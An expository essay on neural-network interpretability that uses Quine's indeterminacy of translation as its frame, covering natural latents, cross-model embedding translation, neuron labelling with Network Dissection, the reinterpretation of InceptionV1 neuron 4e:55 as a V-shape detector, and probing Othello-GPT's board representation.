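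For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's guarantee covers this choice only if she can recover her latent from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂, so she must be able to recover her latent from either variable alone, which is redundancy. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

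Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, so the theorem also comes with error bounds. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often is usually the same in both batches. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

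A companion essay, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, tests the idea on real data. The same clustering algorithm was run twice, from different starting points, on a standard set of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. Each run sorted the flowers into groups. The uncertainty about a flower's group in one run was 1.57 bits, and it fell to 0.22 bits once the flower's group in the other run was known. The result is encouraging, but the test was very easy. Both runs used the same four measurements, and the mediation condition held exactly only because the algorithm assumes it. The two runs also made somewhat different predictions about new flowers, and the essay acknowledges that it has no method for taking this into account.

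The essay also argues that children must narrow down the possible meanings of a word before they hear it. They can often learn a new word from a handful of examples, but if a word could stand for any function of what a child sees, the child would need more examples than there are atoms in the known universe to find the right one. I find this convincing about children, but it doesn't refute Quine. It shows that people share a strong bias towards some meanings. A linguist can rely on that bias when she studies other people, but we have less reason to expect it in an image network.

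The theorem doesn't settle the choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" either. "A rabbit is present" and "an undetached rabbit part is present" are true in exactly the same situations, so mathematically they are one variable. Wentworth and Lorell address the problem of theories that make the same predictions with different internal structures, for which they cite a different paper of Quine's, from 1975.

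They help more with the disjunction problem. Suppose a field contains only horses and cows, and the two observations are an animal's hoofprint and its call. Once we know whether the animal is a horse or a cow, the hoofprint doesn't help us predict the call any further. Now suppose we sort the animals into "horse or cow at night" and "cow by day". Within the first group, a cloven print still predicts mooing, so mediation fails. An agent with only this disjunctive variable would miss a connection in the data, which gives it a reason to separate cows from horses.

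Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that any neuron or direction in Bob stands for Alice's concept. Bob can satisfy it by storing a copy of X₁, since Alice's concept is then a function of what he has stored. People and networks also don't make identical predictions, and many sets of data have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal bandwidth or unreliable inputs to end up using natural latents where these exist, but they offer this as an intuition, not as part of the proof.

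### Do networks arrive at the same structure?

Whether networks converge is an empirical question. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network handles images and another text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and suggested that the networks were converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

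One of their measures compares two lists for each of 1,024 captioned pictures. The first list contains the ten other pictures whose activations in an image network are closest to that picture's. The second contains the ten other captions whose activations in a language model are closest to those of its caption. The score is the number of pictures on the first list whose captions are on the second. The lists overlapped more when the models were more capable.

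Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and used the similarity to translate. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network produces for a whole text, and two networks usually produce completely different lists for the same text. Jha and colleagues' system, vec2vec, learned to translate between two networks without pairs of embeddings of the same text, which would be the obvious training data. They gave it one network's embeddings of a million passages and the other network's embeddings of a million different passages.

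Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec to meet several requirements at once. Its translations had to fool a second network trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. An embedding translated into the other network's space and back had to return to where it started. Two texts that were close together before translation had to be about as close afterwards. For one pair of networks, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly, but this fell to zero when they removed either of the last two requirements.

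Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from one network to another and looked for each one's nearest neighbour among 8,192 candidates. The nearest neighbour was the right text 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of text-only networks. For networks built on different base models, comparing the embeddings without translation did no better than guessing. The method was much less reliable further from its training data. On medical records, matching accuracy between networks with different base models ranged from 1% to 60%, and accuracy to and from CLIP, a network trained on both images and text, ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best run.

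Quine's linguist can at least see the rabbit when the speaker says "Gavagai". Vec2vec has no shared scene to observe and no texts paired across the two networks, so it works out the translation from patterns within each network's embeddings. It succeeds because the relations between texts are similar in both networks, so its success is evidence of a correspondence and not merely of matching entries. But it doesn't show what either network's embeddings are about. If we reinterpreted both networks' embeddings as being about rabbit parts instead of rabbits, the translation would work exactly as before.

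Recent evidence for the broader hypothesis is more mixed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several popular similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is width, because some scores are fairly high by chance when a network produces many numbers per input and the researcher has few inputs. The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by chance alone.

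Gröger and colleagues corrected for this with a null model. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. They then counted only the similarity above what shuffling usually produced. For measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data, most of the trend disappeared. The correlation between one such measure, linear CKA, and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between lists of ten neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry.

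In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items, then counted how many links the two networks in each pair shared. This score was above chance for all 204 pairs, and it generally rose with capability. When they also required the distances to agree, the trend weakened for both local and global measures. They concluded that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how closely those things are related. They tested only one kind of global structure, so this may not hold for others.

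The most recent evidence shows that the networks share a lot of structure, but that this structure is coarse. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched image networks to language models without any captioned pictures. Isola, who helped propose the original hypothesis, is a co-author. Their method sorts the images and the texts into 30 clusters each, finds the pairing that best preserves the relations between clusters, and then refines the match item by item. It builds on Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a simpler successor to vec2vec.

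They scored a match by the fraction of wrong candidates that came out closer than the right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 0. Their method averaged 0.154, so among 10,000 captions, about 1,500 wrong ones would on average rank above the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scores 0.0006. Vec2vec was generally close to guessing on this task. Their method still sorted pictures into ten everyday categories correctly 47% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. An interpreter might therefore learn from shared structure that a feature has to do with animals, but she would be unlikely to learn whether the animal was a rabbit or a hare.

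It is also unclear how much of the agreement between networks comes from the world they share, because people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions and text that these models learned from. Two networks might agree about rabbits because rabbits are a distinct kind of thing, or because both learned from people who already had the word. Either explanation would help someone who wants to use human labels on these networks, but only the first would support the claim that any capable system is bound to arrive at our concepts.

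### What the network interpreter can do

Someone interpreting a network can do many things that Quine's linguist could not. She can record every activation, whereas the linguist has only what people say and do. She can show the network the same picture a thousand times with one detail changed, without the earlier versions affecting its response. She can set a single feature to zero and see what changes. She can often search the training data for cows at night. The linguist has to guess whether a speaker who says "Gavagai" at dusk has made a mistake, but the interpreter can trace the error's effect on every later layer.

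The linguist has one large advantage over the interpreter of a neural network, because she is studying other people. They have eyes like hers, are about her size, and probably also see rabbits as food. These similarities make "rabbit" a sensible first guess and "rabbit stage" an unreasonable one. An image network has had no contact with live rabbits, and it may depend on textures that people hardly notice. The interpreter has better instruments than the linguist, but her first guesses are less reliable, so she should rely more on tests and less on how natural a label sounds.

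Access to the internals does much to solve the disjunction problem, because "horse" and "horse or cow at night" give different predictions about the network in some cases. It doesn't remove Quine's indeterminacy. He held that the choice between translation manuals would remain open even if we knew every physical fact about the speakers, and a complete record of a network's activations is only more physical facts. The colleague who prefers "undetached rabbit part" can accept the whole record and keep his label by adjusting his others.

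If two sets of labels give the same predictions for every input and every intervention, choosing between them will never change how anyone monitors or repairs the network. For most purposes, then, the translator can use "rabbit" because it is shorter than "rabbit parts". But the indeterminacy counts against the claim that the network represents rabbits *as opposed to* rabbit parts, since no measurement supports that contrast.

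The measurements may not settle another choice, which has more practical consequences. Before the linguist can translate any words, she has to decide where one word ends and the next begins. The network interpreter likewise has to decide which neurons or directions to treat as units. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true breakdown, and they draw a comparison with biology, where one scientist studies an organ, another its cells and a third the molecules inside them. Two researchers might divide the same layer into different features, label all of them accurately, and end up with lists that don't match entry by entry. Unlike "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", these lists can lead to different decisions, because they give the researchers different features to switch off.

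## The image neuron first labelled cats and cars, then V-shapes

The easiest units to choose for labelling are neurons, because a network is already divided into them. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) suggest that a single neuron could be a meaningful variable for the layers that follow. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues built Network Dissection, a system that automatically labelled the neurons of image networks from a list fixed in advance. Because the list and the labelling rule are fixed, anyone can work out exactly when a label would fail and which labels the system could never give.

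### Choosing labels from a fixed list

Bau and colleagues gathered about 63,000 pictures covering nearly 1,200 concepts. Many of the concepts were objects or parts of objects, such as "cat" and "wheel", and the rest were colours, materials, textures and kinds of scene. For most concepts, people had outlined the regions of each picture that showed the concept by hand.

The networks they studied apply each neuron at many positions in a picture, so a neuron produces a coarse map of activations instead of one number. Network Dissection enlarged this map to the size of the picture. It then set a threshold for each neuron so that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations, counted over all positions in all pictures, lay above it. The places above the threshold made up the neuron's active region. Finally, the system compared the active region with the outlines for every concept on the list, using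 a score called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The counts covered the whole collection of pictures. A neuron qualified as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, the highest-scoring one became the label.

Here is an example with invented figures. A neuron's active region covers 1,000 pixels, the cats cover 4,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. Together the two regions cover 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, so "cat" scores 400/4,600 = 0.087. Car fronts cover 2,000 pixels and share 200 with the active region, so "car front" scores 200/2,800 = 0.071. Both pass, "cat" is higher, and the neuron gets the label "cat", although 600 of its 1,000 active pixels are not on cats at all. (The threshold of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. Even if every active pixel were on a cat,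 the score would only be 1,000/4,000 = 0.25.)

Suppose the neuron actually responds to V-shapes, which happen to be common on cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If someone had outlined all the V-shapes, the outlines might have covered 1,500 pixels, 800 of them in the active region, for a score of 800/1,700 = 0.47. But nobody put "V-shape" on the list, and using more pictures would not have added it. Network Dissection is circular in vocabulary, and a reader can't tell this from its output, which shows the word "cat" beside a passing score.

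The system does much better on circularity in evidence. People drew the outlines without knowing anything about the network, and a neuron that matched nothing got no label. But with 1,200 concepts to try, some neurons would match one by luck. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating a layer, which replaces its neurons with an equal number of random directions. The rotated layer contains the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation. If the neurons' matches came from luck, the random directions should have matched about as many concepts, but they matched far fewer. This is good evidence that the neurons in these networks align with human concepts to some extent, although it doesn't show whether "cat" is the right label for any particular neuron.

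Interventions supplied another kind of evidence by showing that a network used the neurons its labels picked out. *What One Neuron Knows*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes a network that recognised ski resorts using neurons for snow, mountains, trees and houses. When researchers set those neurons to zero, the network no longer recognised ski resorts, and when they shifted the values in the right way, it classified the scene as a bedroom.

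DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks, one at a time and in groups, and found that "cat neurons" and others with an obvious label were no more important to performance than neurons whose activity made no sense to an observer. So a researcher who studies only the neurons with a match on the list can miss much of what the network depends on.

### Hangars, and longer lists

A neuron labelled "airplane" may also be active on empty hangars. If "hangar" isn't on the list of concepts, the pixels on hangars lower the score for "airplane" a little but don't change the label. This is the disjunction problem again, since the neuron may detect airplanes and respond to hangars by mistake, or it may detect anything found at airfields. Intersection over union can't distinguish these accounts, because a stray pixel on a hangar lowers the score as much as one on a teapot.

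One remedy is to let labels combine the listed concepts with "and", "or" and "not". In the invented example, "cat or car front" covers 6,000 pixels and shares 600 with the active region, so it scores 600/6,400 = 0.094, higher than either concept alone. But searching more combinations can never lower the best score and will often raise it, so some of the improvement would appear even for a neuron with no coherent role. The combined label also doesn't explain why the neuron responds to both cats and car fronts.

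Another remedy is to use a much longer list of words. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2022, needs no outlines. It uses CLIP, the network trained on images and text, to score how well each word fits each picture. It then picks the word whose scores rise and fall most closely with the neuron's activations. A researcher can use any words, such as the 20,000 most common in English, and can add "V-shape" in a few seconds.

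The researcher still supplies the vocabulary, but it is now so large that missing words are a smaller problem. But CLIP now scores the labels, and it was trained on captions. People who caption a photograph of a cat seldom mention that its face is V-shaped, so CLIP may give "V-shape" a low score on just the pictures where it matters, and the label could be rejected even though it is on the list.

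### The neuron that seemed to mix cats and cars

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an essay that treated single neurons and the connections between them as worth studying individually. Much of their work was on InceptionV1, an image network Google released in 2014. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the same series, describes disagreement among researchers at the time about whether networks are made of features tracking "articulable properties of images", meaning properties a person could put into words.

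Most of the neurons in *Zoom In* supported the hopeful side. An exception was neuron 55 in layer 4e (4e:55), which was active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues examined it with feature visualisation, in which an algorithm starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers saw no property that these shared, so they concluded that the neuron was polysemantic.

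The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) cited it when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* claimed that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models had found polysemantic ones. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Superposition was also the main reason researchers built learned dictionaries. One popular explainer even told readers that tests had ruled out a unifying concept such as "sleekness".

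A test of "sleekness" can rule out that concept but not every unifying concept, because nobody has a list of them all. "Arbitrary mixture" is a stronger claim than it sounds, because it means that no good single label exists. The usual evidence for it is that some people looked for a label and didn't find one, so the verdict depends on the observer's vocabulary just as much as the label "cat" does.

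### Rereading the same pictures

On 15 October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejected the cats-and-cars reading he had helped to make famous. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. In his account, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he opened the grid of cat and car pictures he had seen hundreds of times, wondered for a few seconds what one thing the neuron might be detecting, and saw that it was a V-shape.

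At that point the evidence for the new label was circular, since Cammarata had fitted it to the same pictures that had suggested "cats and cars". The neuron's behaviour on other pictures makes the label more than a redescription. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, 4e:55 is also active on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron is not active on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

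Some of these pictures are much better evidence than others. A fox's face looks like a cat's, so a cat detector might well respond to it by mistake. A pool table looks like neither a cat nor a car, so anyone who believed the old label would have predicted a low activation. The inhibition by round shapes also favours the new label, because nobody would expect it from a detector of cats and cars. The snail's shell is weak evidence, since we would expect a low activation under either label.

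Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying "pointy objects". A dobermann has a long, narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so someone who had only the label "pointy" might easily have guessed that the neuron would be active. Its activation was low. The label "V-shape" makes this easier to accept, but only if we can say what kind of V the dobermann lacks, and we should do so before looking at the activation.

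How Cammarata found the new pictures also matters. If he tried a pool table because of the label, the neuron's activity on that picture is a successful prediction. But if he found the pool table by scrolling through pictures on which the neuron was already active, it helped to form the label and can't also confirm it. A blind test like the one for the coffee direction, with new V-shaped and round objects, would avoid this problem.

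The essay changed on 30 October. HeadTopics reports that a revision clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V-shape as the feature underlying both. Cammarata had first made a different claim, that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". If the neuron responds only to the shape, a V drawn on plain paper should activate it as much as a cat's face of the same size and angle. If the shape is only part of how it detects cats and cars, the cat's face should activate it much more. The whiskers and shiny bonnets in the 2020 visualisations fit the second account better, because whiskers would not help activate a pure V-shape detector.

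Cammarata claims that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like the V-shape one, each detecting a particular pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and that as far as he knows nobody had noticed them. When a neuron puzzles him, he asks how he would describe it if he could not use groups of nouns. Network Dissection's list was mostly nouns for things, though it also included textures and colours. A researcher who thinks in such nouns will see a neuron that detects a pose shared by cars and dogs as responding to two unrelated things.

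Learned dictionaries offer an alternative way to analyze neurons like this one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied one to the early layers of the same network and gave examples of polysemantic neurons that it split into cleaner features, though it was a very early report with no systematic evaluation. It also found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set of curve-detecting neurons. Suppose a dictionary split 4e:55 into a cat feature and a car feature. Both labels might pass every test of when the features are active, yet the split would be misleading if later layers use V-shapes from cats and cars in the same way.

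### Counting neurons with one meaning

Cammarata also disputes another example from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could read it back out. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published example with the right structure. He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained version.

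Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is one of the better tests in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. If superposition were right, smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata reports that their neurons instead covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. The strength of this result depends on who decided that a concept was coarse rather than mixed.

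In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reports.

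The first figure looks better because it counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron that responds to cooking at one pole and tax law at the other counts as two clean poles, although many people would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would be clean in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons.

The audit of GPT-2 XL has a small sampling error, about four percentage points either way for a sample of 500. The definition of "interpretable" is a larger source of uncertainty. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the same model's neurons interpretable, but it counted a neuron only if a short explanation from GPT-4 could predict most of the variation in its activations. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test. thezvi similarly doesn't accept the headline jump from 1.7% to 90% as a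 like-for-like comparison.

Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how weak an activation the auditor tries to explain and on whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. One neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. An auditor who includes the weaker activations may find three meanings instead of one. Cammarata thinks a single score isn't very important and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

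### How loose is "one meaning"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

The examples that invite this objection mostly involve what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one role during training and then adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so the two are related only through "diy". Cammarata would treat this as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. Someone using the neuron's activation to learn about a text would probably say it has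 two separate meanings.

Chains like this are too easy to make. Earlier we imagined a polysemantic neuron that was active on coffee, legal disclaimers and the letter Q. Coffee can be linked to disclaimers through the lawsuit over a hot cup of coffee and the warnings on cups, and to Q because people queue for coffee and "queue" sounds like Q. If an auditor may accept any chain that seems sensible afterwards, no neuron will count as an arbitrary mixture, and the claim that networks are clean becomes circular.

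Recursive generalisation can escape this because it is also a claim about the order in which a neuron learned what it responds to. If it is right, saved copies of the network from different stages of training should show the neuron responding first to "iy", then to "diy", and last to "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked. In a stricter test, one person would predict the order from the finished neuron alone, and another would read the actual order from the saved copies. Invented chains, like the one about coffee, should often fail this test.

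A further control would test the auditors with spliced sets, each made by taking the ten pictures that most activate one neuron and replacing half of them with pictures from an unrelated neuron. The auditors would try to name the one thing that each set has in common. If they found a single meaning for spliced sets nearly as often as for real neurons, a figure of 90% would reflect people's ingenuity more than the network. Sharkey and colleagues warn that arbitrary directions often get plausible explanations too, which is a reason to expect the rate for spliced sets to be above zero.

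### Testing the labels by prediction and by output

Goodfire's technical companion, published on 10 November, relies less on an auditor's sense of what belongs together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They accept that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what we call one concept, so they sort its activations by function. For each activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used it, then group similar patterns into modes. If we applied this method to 4e:55, its responses to cats and cars would be one mode if both came from the same angle detectors and fed the same later neurons. If one came from fur and the other from headlights, they would be two modes, even if a person found a word that covered both.

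Most of the neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, its prediction error (the loss) rose by only 2.9%. This partly justifies concentrating on strong activations, which had looked like a convenient choice in Cammarata's audits.

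AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, and a separate judge model used the descriptions in three tests. The judge predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. It also guessed the neuron's activation word by word. When the researchers switched a neuron off and used these guesses in its place, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

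These labels were put to tests they could have failed, which is a large improvement on labelling a neuron after a few seconds with a grid of pictures. The 95% is the least impressive result, because text that activates a neuron is easy to tell from random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the labels "American states" or "mountains" might do nearly as well as "Colorado". Writing a text that activates the neuron very strongly is harder, and it shows that the description names something sufficient to activate the neuron. The description could still be incomplete, because a text full of Colorado would activate the neuron just as strongly if the neuron had a second role.

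Tigges and colleagues found such a neuron, with a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. At least two single labels could cover both modes. The label might be about weather and place, because tornadoes occur on the plains of eastern Colorado, or about spelling, because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado". If the first label were right, the neuron should also respond to a storm in Kansas, and if the second were right, it should respond to "avocado" and "desperado". If it responded to none of these, it would be sensible to give the neuron two labels.

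A neuron's label can also come from its effect on the model's output, as in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely on two questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John). Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

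"John" leaves much less room for interpretation than "related to coffee", because anyone can check whether the neuron raises the probability of that word. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons are active on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can have many unrelated causes and one consistent effect. Whether such a neuron has "one meaning" depends on whether we describe its causes or its effect.

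### Discovery or stretched word

A broader label nearly always covers more of what a neuron responds to, and "thing" would cover everything. To judge a broader label, we also need to know how often it applies when the neuron is inactive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a neuron is strongly active on 200 of 10,000 pictures, and that people who haven't seen the activations sort all 10,000 by three possible labels.

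| Label | Pictures it applies to | Active pictures among them | Share of the 200 active pictures covered | Share of the label's pictures that are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or car front | 500 | 160 | 80% | 32% |
| V-shape | 3,000 | 190 | 95% | 6% |
| Large V filling most of the frame | 220 | 180 | 90% | 82% |

"V-shape" predicts the neuron's activity poorly, although it covers more of the active pictures than "cat or car front" and would seem the better label to an interpreter who looked only at those pictures. V-shapes appear nearly everywhere, including in roofs, collars and tree branches, and the neuron ignores most of them. If someone predicted activity whenever a picture contained a V-shape, 94% of those predictions would be wrong. The third label covers slightly fewer of the active pictures but predicts far better. Replacing the first label with the third would be a discovery,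 whereas replacing it with "V-shape" would mostly broaden the wording.

Nearly all the published examples for 4e:55 are pictures that activate the neuron. They show that the label "cats and cars" was too narrow, but we can't tell from them how many V-shapes fail to activate it, so the exact label is still uncertain.

In one of Cammarata's examples from a language model, a single label convincingly unifies inputs that seemed unrelated. He found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns text into strings of apparently random characters. This finally looked like an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr". Translating the Bengali led back to "pr" as well. He couldn't have stretched the label to fit the addresses, because the rules of Base64 fix what they decode to, regardless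 of the neuron.

Even here, a rival label is worth testing. In Base64, "price" becomes cHJpY2U=, and the encoding of any text that starts with "pr" and another lower-case letter also starts with cHJ. So the neuron might have learned only the string cHJ, without anything like decoding. The phrase "a price" becomes YSBwcmljZQ==, which encodes the same word but does not contain cHJ. If the neuron were also active on that phrase's encoding, the broader label would be justified.

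Even a good label for 4e:55 wouldn't explain what the network does with a V-shape. Nanda argues that understanding a network means explaining how its neurons work together, and he worries that we can't guarantee a complete picture of any one of them. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could serve a plan to take over the world whenever it was active together with a neuron for socks. If we knew how later layers of InceptionV1 use 4e:55, we could make predictions that a dictionary entry for that neuron alone wouldn't support. For example, if they combine the V-shape with fur to recognise cats and with headlights to recognise cars, then setting 4e:55 to zero should make the network worse at recognising both, and adding headlights to a picture of a pool table should move its answer towards "car".

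## The Othello network: black and white, or mine and yours

Nobody has a complete list of what an image network ought to detect, so we have no correct answers to check a label such as "V-shape" against. For a board game we do, because we can write down what is on every square at every point in the game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this advantage in *Emergent World Representations* to study a network trained on Othello.

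In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip several times, so its colour depends on later moves as well as on who placed it.

Othello-GPT is a small language model with eight layers, each of which produces 512 numbers for every move. It reads games as lists of moves, and its vocabulary contains only the names of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. Li and colleagues never gave it the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

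The version trained on random games made an illegal move its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate was 0.02%, so memorising whole games can't explain the result.

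### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the activations. For each square, a probe took the 512 numbers that a layer produced after a move and classified the square as black, white or empty. A simple program can compute the true board from the moves, so they knew the right answer for every example. They trained the probes on 80% of the examples and measured errors on the rest.

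They used two kinds of probe. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations through a layer of its own neurons, so it can do some calculation before producing an answer. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind across the Othello network's layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
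|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear results are even worse than they look, because the probes on the trained networks were only a little better than coin tosses at telling black from white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, so about 53% of the squares have discs. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 26.5% of all squares. Finding the empty squares is easy, since a square outside the centre is empty unless it appears in the list of moves.

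Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, but in a form that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Changing the labels

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reused the network trained on random games but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Since the players alternate, a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" with each move.

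With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly in 1,000 games that Nanda and colleagues had kept out of training. In the same comparison, linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0%, and nonlinear ones reached 98.7%.

A little algebra shows how this could happen. Let c be the colour of a disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Let p be the player about to move, coded the same way, and let o be the disc's ownership, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

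c = o × p

and we can check all four combinations:

| Ownership (o) | Player to move (p) | o × p | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine (+1) | Black (+1) | +1 | Black |
| Mine (+1) | White (−1) | −1 | White |
| Yours (−1) | Black (+1) | −1 | White |
| Yours (−1) | White (−1) | +1 | Black |

Suppose the activations contain one direction for o and another for p, but none for their product. A linear probe for colour can then only compute a score of the form

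s = a·o + b·p + d

and answer "black" when s is positive and "white" when it is negative. In the two black rows, the scores are a + b + d and −a − b + d. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2d, must be positive. In the two white rows, the scores are a − b + d and −a + b + d. Both must be negative, but their sum is also 2d. No choice of weights can satisfy both requirements, so every linear probe gets at least one of the four combinations wrong.

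A nonlinear probe needs only two neurons of its own to get all four right. If f replaces negative numbers with zero, then

c = f(o + p) + f(−o − p) − 1

When o and p match, one of the first two terms is 2 and the other is 0, so the answer is +1. When they differ, both terms are 0 and the answer is −1.

The algebra works equally well with either set of labels, because o = c × p is also true. If the network had directions for colour and player to move instead, the linear colour probe would have succeeded and the ownership probe would have failed. A linear colour probe trained only on positions where black is about to move should also work well on other such positions, but get the colours backwards when white is about to move.

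### What a good probe can't prove

A probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself can learn, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an earlier language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag.

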